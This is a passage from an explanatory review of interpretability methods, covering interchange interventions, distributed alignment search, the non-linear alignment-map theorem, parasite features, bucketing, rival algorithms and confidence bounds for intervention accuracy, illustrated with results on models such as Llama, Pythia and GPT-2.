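1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger effect.
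2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference shows no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap while holding attention fixed. For each test pair and place, this check takes at most five forward passes that include a swap. It works for directions found by any method. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B reading "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", with source inputs that express the opposite opinion. Effects are multiples of the total effect.

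| Place | Whole-state patching | DAS | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last token, top layer | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | – | 0.01 |

"Cherished" in layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" in layer 8 without the reference, but less important with it. Most of the effect at "cherished" comes from changes in attention that the source state does not cause by itself.

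An excess shows that the swap moved the output further than the network's own state would have, but it does not show that the direction is wrong. The hidden-state direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful in GPT-2 also exceeded whole-state patching, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. A direction is not necessarily right when there is no excess either, since the mixed direction in the three-unit network changes the output by 4, the same amount as copying the whole state. The check measures how much of an effect the network accounts for, so researchers need other evidence about which direction carries the variable.

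Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference when the high-level model predicts something other than the source input's answer. In the price task, for example, when the base amount is below its bracket and the source amount is above its own, copying only "above the lower bound" should change the output, even though copying both comparisons should not.

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only pairs whose predicted output is the source input's own answer. They used only pretrained models without instruction tuning, and in the earlier layers they tested only one-dimensional subspaces. Their figures therefore do not show how much of the effect in Alpaca, where the subspaces had several hundred dimensions, came from the search.

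## How much freedom the alignment map may have

In the theory of causal abstraction, an experimenter may re-express a hidden state with any invertible function, called the alignment map, before swapping coordinates. In DAS this map is a rotation, so DAS looks for variables only in linear subspaces.

A rotation can miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the position. Suppose the vector for A has length 1 in first position and 0.1 in second. The vectors for the sequence "A A" then sum to 1.1 along A's direction. A rotation can isolate this total, but not the 1 that comes from the first position.

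Linear alignment maps may miss real variables, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every invertible map is allowed, essentially any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Nobody has a principled way to choose a set of maps between these extremes.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Under the theorem, if a network and an algorithm meet five conditions, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention on the network match the algorithm. IIA is then exactly 1 over all possible pairs of inputs. The match also covers swaps of several variables at once. The conditions are:

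1. All possible inputs could appear in a single list, even an endless one.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the hidden state makes the network give that answer without a tie. No real input has to produce this setting.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
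5. The network gives the same answer as the algorithm on every ordinary input.

The first condition holds for text, since each prompt is a finite string of tokens. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic. The third can fail, because some models have tokens that no hidden state can make the most likely output, but this seems rare in practice.

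The fifth condition limits "any algorithm" in the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem covers both the boundary and midpoint algorithms for the price task, since the two give the same answer for every input.

### Why the theorem holds

We can number every possible input to a network that solves the price task perfectly. For example, the input with the bracket 2.00–6.00 and the amount 1.00 could be number 17, and the input with the bracket 3.00–8.00 and the amount 5.00 could be number 42. Because every input has its own hidden state, we can choose an alignment map that writes the input's number into every coordinate. With two coordinates, the map sends the first input's hidden state to (17, 17) and the second's to (42, 42).

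Let the first coordinate stand for "above the lower bound". Copying it from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse map sends it to. The boundary algorithm predicts Yes for this swap, so we choose a hidden state that makes the network output Yes. The third condition guarantees that one exists. For the midpoint algorithm, we build another map that sends (42, 17) to a hidden state that makes the network output No. Each algorithm then passes every test on the same network, under its own map.

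There are always hidden states left to pick from, because the inputs and their combinations form a countable list, while even a tiny region of the hidden space has uncountably many points. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, adding the states that earlier swaps create to the list. When an input serves as its own source, the result is (17, 17), an ordinary state, and the fifth condition ensures that the output is correct.

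The map in effect already contains the algorithm's prediction for every swap. A rotation doesn't have this freedom because, once we choose its directions, the formula for a distributed interchange intervention determines where every mixed state goes.

### Flexible maps on random networks

No one could build this answer key for a real model, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested how much a map learned by gradient descent can achieve. Their non-linear map was a reversible residual network, a neural network in which every step has an exact inverse. Adding layers or neurons makes it more flexible.

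They first repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. With rotations, IIA for the two comparisons again fell sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier drop therefore shows that the comparisons become hard to isolate linearly in the third layer, but doesn't show that they are gone.

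The researchers also applied the maps to an untrained network of the same kind, with random weights. Their most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the network's first layer. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

The language-model experiments tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order or in reverse the second time. The swaps took place in the middle layer.

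Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights, and the two smallest scored lower after full training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a narrow range of directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

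The theorem does not cover these random models, since they fail its fifth condition. Their perfect scores can hold only for the tested pairs, because an input paired with itself would still produce the model's usual answer, which is often wrong.

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training advanced. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

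This is some evidence that rotations measure something the model has learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also point out that rotations sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

### Maps that exist and maps that gradient descent can find

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists. It does not imply that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

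The hierarchical-equality task provides an example of this gap. One of the three algorithms stores the identity of the first object, and even the non-linear map reached an IIA of only about 50% for it. With 1.28 million training pairs, IIA stayed at or below 55% even on the training pairs. With 1,000 training pairs, it exceeded 99% on those pairs, so the map could memorise a small set but not a large one.

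The hidden states probably contained enough information to recover the first object, since the researchers found no two among 1.28 million inputs with the same hidden state. But inputs with the same results on both comparisons had very similar hidden states. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the hidden states of such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in at least one comparison. To recover the first object, a map would have to amplify these small differences correctly for every input.

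The language-model results showed a similar weakness. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the learned map had a low IIA on the test sentences. The maps in the main experiments had succeeded on pairs excluded from training, so an ordinary held-out test was not strict enough to reveal the problem.

The theorem is therefore a strong argument against treating a high IIA as sufficient evidence when the map is unrestricted, but a weaker one against a particular learned map that also works on clearly different inputs. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, since a complex probe can memorise a variable that the network barely represents. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but never agreed on a solution.

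### Which maps should count

Philosophers have debated an older version of this problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough for implementation, ordinary objects implement almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping also has to preserve causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement is too weak if it means only that swaps have the predicted effects under some invertible map.

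Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They do not name one correct class of maps. They think the choice should depend on what we want from a computational explanation, and that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides.

One of their examples is a circuit that receives two pairs of objects. Writing true as +1 and false as −1, one unit, d₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing reads it. Another unit, d₂, computes the answer directly from all four objects. It is +1 if both pairs match or neither does, and −1 otherwise. We can describe the same circuit with two new coordinates:

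b₁ = d₁ and b₂ = d₁ × d₂.

The coordinate b₂ is +1 exactly when the second pair matches. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base input, so (b₁, b₂) = (1, −1), and only the second matches in the source input, so (b₁, b₂) = (−1, 1). Copying b₁ from the source into the base gives (−1, −1). Converting back gives d₂ = (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the output changes from −1 to +1. A two-step algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results predicts the same change, because neither pair now matches and the two results are therefore equal.

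All other swaps succeed too, even though the circuit never uses d₁. The multiplication in the map carries out the algorithm's second step. Geiger, Harding and Icard still see a sense in which the circuit represents the first comparison, because the operation that sets b₁ has the right effect on the output. They acknowledge that this operation is indirect, and that looser rules for maps may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

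They use three criteria for whether part of a system represents a property, such as "the second pair matches". The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first criterion. Interchange interventions are supposed to test the second, but in the circuit above, whether the system appears to use d₁ depends on the alignment map.

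The possibility of error also limits how far researchers should pursue a perfect score. Suppose a network sometimes treats two different objects as the same and gives a wrong answer. We would naturally say that it has misrepresented the objects. An algorithm with the same mistake built in would fit the network better, but under that algorithm the internal state would count as correct. To describe the state as an error, researchers have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. Wu and colleagues recommended that future work look for an algorithm that also predicts Alpaca's mistakes. Such an algorithm could raise IIA, but it would count the internal states behind those mistakes as correct.

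How much a linear map misses in practice depends on how often language models store variables non-linearly. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that no one knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. This may no longer be true, as *Parasite Features* (2026) refers to growing evidence of representations that may not be purely linear.

However, the best-known examples do not clearly contradict the remark. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are curved, but each can fit inside a linear subspace with several dimensions, which a rotation can isolate as a whole. *Parasite Features* cites work by Feucht and colleagues on months, where DAS succeeded with small linear subspaces. The non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task raised IIA for cities, but the extra flexibility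 of the maps could explain this.

### Gender and the number of a verb

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem but does not rule out false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate this in *Parasite Features* with a rule no competent English model should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

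A linear map can make swaps behave as if the model used the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The map needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by the subject's gender, and a steering direction, along which a change in the hidden state changes the output from "is" to "are". If the model does not use the first direction to control the second, linking them in the map yields a parasite feature.

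The researchers first imagine adding a neuron to a language model to record gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. Let g be this neuron's value, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and let n be the position along the steering direction, negative for "is" and positive for "are". The state (g, n) might then be (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman", since both subjects are singular.

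When an invertible linear map swaps one coordinate, the new state is

h′ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w.

The swap reads the difference between the two states along r and writes it along w. In a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, but in a general linear map they can differ, as long as r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying from "woman" into "man" reads a difference of 2 and adds 2w = (2, 2). The new state is (1, 1), and the model outputs "are".

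A rotation that uses the direction halfway between the two axes adds only (1, 1), which gives (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". If gender separated the groups more widely, with g at −2 and +2, the swap would succeed. It would add (2, 2) and change (−2, −1) to (0, 1), so the output would be "are". A rotation can therefore find a parasite feature too, but under stricter conditions, because it cannot amplify what it reads.

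For general linear maps, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a parasite feature exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Let w = (1, λ), so that λ sets the amplification. If the two directions are perpendicular, λ has to satisfy

(M + t)/2δ < λ < m/s.

Here δ is the smallest distance of either group from the midpoint between them, and s is the largest difference within a group. A state determines the output only if it is more than t from zero along the steering direction. M is the largest distance from zero among ordinary states, and m is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the threshold at t or −t. The lower limit ensures that swaps between groups change the output, and the upper limit ensures that swaps within a group do not.

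In the example, M and δ are both 1. If t is 0.5, then m is 0.5. If gender values also vary by up to 0.2 within a group, λ can be anything between 0.75 and 2.5, which includes the value of 1 used above.

Makelov and colleagues' subspace illusion is a special case of a parasite feature in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. In general, the discriminative direction need not be disconnected, and the steering direction can be one that the model uses on ordinary sentences. The swapped state may therefore look normal even though these particular inputs would never produce it.

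### Parasite features in trained models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state, applies a 2 × 2 linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. They scored the gender task on the same logarithmic scale as CausalGym because the models do not follow the false rule on ordinary sentences, so there is no baseline accuracy to compare with.

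In Pythia-1B, this map gave gender strong control over the verb's number, more than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.83 with the richer map and 2.03 with a rotation, changing the odds by factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, with a best score of 2.53 compared with 2.46. Standard DAS with a single direction can therefore find this false rule in a trained model without the richer map.

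Another test asked for the overall sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make Llama-3.1 8B's answer depend on whether the noun referred to entertainment or food. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between the two topics made the target answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer. The non-linear maps in the name task had failed on new names, but this parasite feature carried over to new words, so success on new vocabulary is not enough to show that a model uses a variable.

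Nobody would propose these rules as explanations of a language model, so finding them does little harm. The carry in two-digit addition is different because it is a plausible variable that researchers already look for. In MIB, rotations failed to align the carry in Llama-3.1 8B.

The richer map succeeded, with its best result in layer 20. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry from the units column, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Copying the carry value from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 81, and it usually did. An experimenter who looked only at IIA might conclude that the model stores the carry in these two dimensions.

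But the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a new map for each amount, and each map succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases. No sensible algorithm for addition turns 91 into 88 when the carry disappears. The method's success when the carry changes the answer by 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model computes the sum this way.

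### Telling a parasite feature from a real variable

As a diagnostic, the researchers plotted the two dimensions of the richer map and covered the plot with a grid of points. For each point, they took a random test prompt, moved its hidden state to that point in the two dimensions, left the other dimensions alone, and recorded how the output changed.

If the model really uses a variable, each group of prompts should already be in the region that produces its own output. The researchers found this pattern for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, where prompts with singular subjects were in the region for singular verbs and prompts with plural subjects were in the region for plural verbs.

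The carry and the false gender rule looked different. The two groups of prompts were at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the output did not change. The regions that did change the output were at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

Suppose the problems with a carry are near (−1, 1) and those without one are near (1, −1). Swapping only the first coordinate moves a problem to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where there are no ordinary problems, and the answer changes by 10. Swapping both coordinates would move the problem to the other group's usual position, and the answer would stay the same. The answer changes only because the first swap separates two coordinates that normally vary together.

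Perpendicular directions suggest a parasite feature but do not prove one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite feature as a link between two causally independent directions, and they acknowledge that independence is hard to define inside a neural network. In the gender task, grammar establishes independence, because a subject's gender does not affect the number of an English verb. But a carry does affect the tens digit, so the case against the carry feature has to rest on the geometry and other experiments.

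One such experiment removed the two dimensions from the hidden state in layer 20 and let the model finish the calculation. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a reported spread of 0.13 points. If units digits are random, 45% of problems involve a carry, so a model that lost all information about the carry would get roughly half the problems wrong.

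This is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama does not depend on these two dimensions to add. When researchers remove a component from a language model, later layers may compensate by recovering the missing information from elsewhere. The dimensions could therefore play a role in the intact model despite the small drop. Llama could also store a carry in a non-linear form that neither rotations nor this slightly richer map can isolate.

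## Partial fits, rival algorithms and new inputs

Two different networks could both have an IIA of 0.78. In one, a swap has a 78% chance of matching the algorithm whichever inputs it involves. In the other, the inputs fall into two groups, containing 75% and 25% of them. Swaps within a group always match, and they make up 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of all swaps. Swaps between the groups match 41% of the time, so the IIA is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.41 = 0.78.

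In the first network, the algorithm is unreliable on all inputs. The chance that ten given inputs pass every swap with one another is about 2 in 10 billion. In the second, the algorithm makes no mistakes on three quarters of the inputs, as long as the source input comes from the same group. This difference is visible in the pattern of successes and failures but not in the average.

### Finding the inputs where an algorithm works

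Li and colleagues look for this pattern with a method they call bucketing:

1. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count against the algorithm.
2. They find a candidate alignment with DAS or whole-state patching.
3. They draw a graph in which each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions.
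4. They search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present.
5. They train a classifier to predict an input's bucket, and test it on new inputs.

The last step matters because the researchers choose the buckets after seeing which swaps succeed. If nothing about an input predicts its bucket, the grouping may be an accident of the sample.

In the BERT experiments, Geiger and colleagues used a stricter version of this idea that allowed no failed swaps within a group. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard in general. Li and colleagues therefore start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and add others one at a time, as long as the group stays dense enough.

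Their clearest example uses GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned to read six tokens and evaluate

(A and B) or C.

Each letter stands for a comparison between two of the tokens and is true half the time. The model answered 99.7% of test inputs correctly. The researchers then ran DAS with a high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in layer 7, IIA was about 0.78.

The larger bucket at this location consisted mostly of inputs for which "A and B" is false. For these inputs the answer equals C, so a subspace that stores only C gives the same results as one that stores the whole answer.

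A calculation supports this reading. Suppose the subspace stores only C. If C is true on the source input, which happens half the time, the swap makes the output true, which matches the source's answer. If C is false, the output after the swap is the base's value of "A and B", while the predicted output is the source's value. These agree with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to the measured score.

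Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model and repeated the procedure. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at a later position in layer 7, and less well at a position in layer 5, where the buckets differed in whether A was true. They conclude that the model computes (A and B) or C rather than the equivalent (A or C) and (B or C). Searching for "A or C" and "B or C" would test the second formula more directly. The researchers already had labels for A, B and C. On a less familiar task, someone would have to work out what the inputs in a bucket have in common.

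In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given prompts in which ten people each fill a container with a drink, and it had to name the person who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model uses the position of the relevant sentence to find the answer, a mechanism much like the ordering IDs in the belief-tracking study. Patching the whole state at the last token in layer 15 succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs.

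Bucketing showed that the hypothesis worked well for the first three sentences and the last, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected new prompts on which IIA was 90%, while one that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected prompts on which IIA was 98%. The model's hidden states therefore contain information beyond the sentence's position about where the hypothesis works.

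The third experiment shows why a dense bucket should be read with caution. Li and colleagues trained a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, using a version of DAS that also penalises changes to other attributes. IIA on new cities was only 14.3%. With bucketing, they found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

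But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The high scores within these buckets are not evidence that the subspace stores language, even for those cities. The same problem affects the smaller bucket in the logic task, where "A and B" is true and so the answer is always true. A useful bucket has to contain pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change.

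### Using different algorithms for different inputs

If one algorithm fits only some inputs, another may fit the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) build high-level models that switch between algorithms depending on the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Through layer 4, they could use DAS to locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the full sum. In the layers between, x + y was the best-fitting partial sum, but no partial sum fitted all inputs.

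A combined model might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is 4 to 6, and specify no intermediate steps when x is larger. Specifying no steps can't be wrong, but it explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs for which the model specifies an intermediate step.

The benefit of combining algorithms was clearest on a second task, evaluating logical expressions, which has only 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required an IIA of 1 in layer 10, single algorithms covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required 0.8, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them added nothing.

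The method assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded, so a combination with high strength may be little more than a list of the inputs that each algorithm happens to fit. The combination explains more if a simple rule predicts which algorithm fits each input, as sentence position partly did for Gemma.

### Many perfect fits to one small network

Even an IIA of 1 may not identify a unique algorithm. The triviality theorem proves this for unrestricted alignment maps, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues found the same problem with very simple maps in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small networks on logical functions and tried every possible alignment between variables and groups of neurons.

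Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One formula for XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The researchers listed 56 such formulas and tested two of them on this network. They found 159 distinct alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each of the two.

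They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that reproduce its output and then interpreting the neurons in those parts. In the same network, 85 parts computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and they had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four functions did not reduce it further.

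How much this matters depends on where the rival algorithms differ. If two algorithms each reach an IIA of 1 over all pairs, each matches the network on every swap it covers, so they must predict the same output for any swap they both cover. They can differ only on interventions that at least one of them does not cover, such as a change to neurons outside its alignment.

Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs further tests, because choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments. The networks were tiny, so the counts are weak evidence of how many algorithms would fit a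 language model. The researchers argue that anyone who expects larger networks to have a unique explanation should show why.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without choosing a candidate algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing components that do not affect the task, then compare hidden states. The score is near 1 if a model's hidden states resemble the other model's as closely as those of its own variants, and 0 if they always resemble those of its own variants more closely.

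The method distinguished six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. The four that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the two that count. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, similarity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families. However, models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their hidden states similar for reasons other than a shared mechanism.

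### Predicting errors on new inputs

Researchers can choose between alignments with similar scores by testing which is more useful on unfamiliar inputs. The transfer tests on Alpaca measured whether IIA stayed high when the prompt changed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) went further and used alignments to predict which individual answers would be wrong. Most of its experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

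The first method, counterfactual simulation, copies an aligned variable from a new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. In the price task, the variable might be "above the lower bound". If the new prompt's hidden state contains a clear value for it, the other prompts' outputs should change as the algorithm predicts. The more often they do, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it can miss an error if the model stores the wrong value just as clearly.

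The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the aligned subspace and treats the classifier's confidence as a sign that the model's answer is correct. This takes less computation because the model does not have to process extra prompts.

The table compares counterfactual simulation with two alternatives: the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer, and a probe trained to detect correct answers from the last token of the prompt. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50. The confidence column gives the best score from four versions of that method.

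| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the bracket? | Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name is not repeated? | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is the city in? | Different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Extra misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
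| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was less consistent on unchanged prompts. It scored 0.91 on the unchanged price prompts, while the probe scored 0.96. The probe had apparently learned signs of a correct answer that stopped working when the currency symbol changed.

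Both the location and the swaps contribute to the benefit. Training the same kind of probe on the aligned variable's location raised its score for the new currency symbol from 0.63 to 0.69, and using swaps raised it to 0.86. Value probing scored 0.78 on the new symbol but was less reliable across the other tasks.

A higher IIA usually went with better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some alignments in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in these alignments easily, whether or not it answers correctly. They recommend using prediction as a second criterion when two alignments have similar IIA.

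The price task gave another example of steps that depend on the input. Llama sometimes seemed to skip checking the upper bound when the amount was already below the lower bound. An algorithm that always checks both bounds would give the same answers, but for those prompts it would include a step that Llama seemed to skip.

### Stating what a claim covers

Predicting well in ten settings does not guarantee predicting well in an eleventh. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state exactly what quantity they measured, which interventions they used, which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish, and when they expect the result to transfer.

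They illustrate this with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a hidden state, this supports the claim that the information is available there. If changing the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, this supports a claim about the effect of that change on the tested prompts. This result does not show that the researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack. A claim about what would have made the model refuse one particular request needs even stronger evidence.

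By this standard, Alpaca's IIA scores support a narrower claim than "Alpaca checks both bounds". In one prompt template with brackets 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide, for 83% of sampled pairs, swapping either of two learned subspaces at layer 10 and position 75 gave the output that the two-boundary algorithm predicts. The transfer tests extend this claim to particular changes in the prompt.

### Confidence bounds for a score

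The sampled percentage also needs a margin of error. If an experimenter fixes the number of independent swaps, n, in advance, a standard bound on the error at confidence level 1 − δ is

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin of error is ±0.043. This guarantee fails if the experimenter checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good, because each check adds another chance of stopping on a score that is high by luck.

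*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error allowances add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the experimenter can stop at any time. The resulting margin is wider, at ±0.095 after 1,000 swaps.

A second version is much tighter when the results vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, it tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that m is wrong:

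K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × …

Here Y is the score of each swap, and λ is a bet chosen before seeing that score. If m is the true average, the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method can therefore rule out any m for which the wealth reaches 20. In Asiaee's experiments, the method reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

The experiments also show how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. Asiaee simplified an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then swapped a random selection of the kept neurons in both versions. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two versions agreed 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time, so neither figure is clear without the swap probability.

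Searching many candidate places for the best score requires a further correction, the simplest being to divide δ by the number of candidates. For 280 candidates with 1,000 fixed swaps each, the margin becomes ±0.068.

These bounds assume that the swaps are independent. Li and colleagues tried every ordered pair among 512 prompts for Gemma, which produced 261,632 swaps. Because these swaps reuse the same prompts, the margin of error is much larger than it would be for that many independent swaps. More fundamentally, Asiaee notes that a score can have a tight bound without measuring the right thing.

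### Testing the measure on known systems

To test whether IIA measures the right thing, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues built ten such systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, electronic circuits, and a small transformer compiled from a program. For each system they wrote a valid high-level model and deliberately broken alternatives, then compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid.

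Measures based on interventions did best overall. But IIA detected the flaw in only two of six controlled tests, each of which used a subtly flawed explanation. It checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. It also does not test whether the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

The researchers propose a measure called the causal abstraction error, which detected all six flaws. It intervenes on several variables at once and sometimes sets the omitted parts to random values, which should not change the predicted result. Without this randomization, the measure missed two flaws.

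This measure would be difficult to apply to a language model. It requires a way to turn any value of a high-level variable into a matching internal state, whereas IIA can copy a state from another input. Random changes to the rest of a hidden state could also erase the question or the required answer format, changing the output even if the algorithm were right. The measure also evaluates an alignment that someone supplies, so an alignment map complex enough to contain the algorithm's answers could still pass.

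About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare errors took more. In compiled transformers of increasing size, Méloux and colleagues found that the number needed depended mainly on how often the wrong explanation made a wrong prediction. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of randomly chosen interventions, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.
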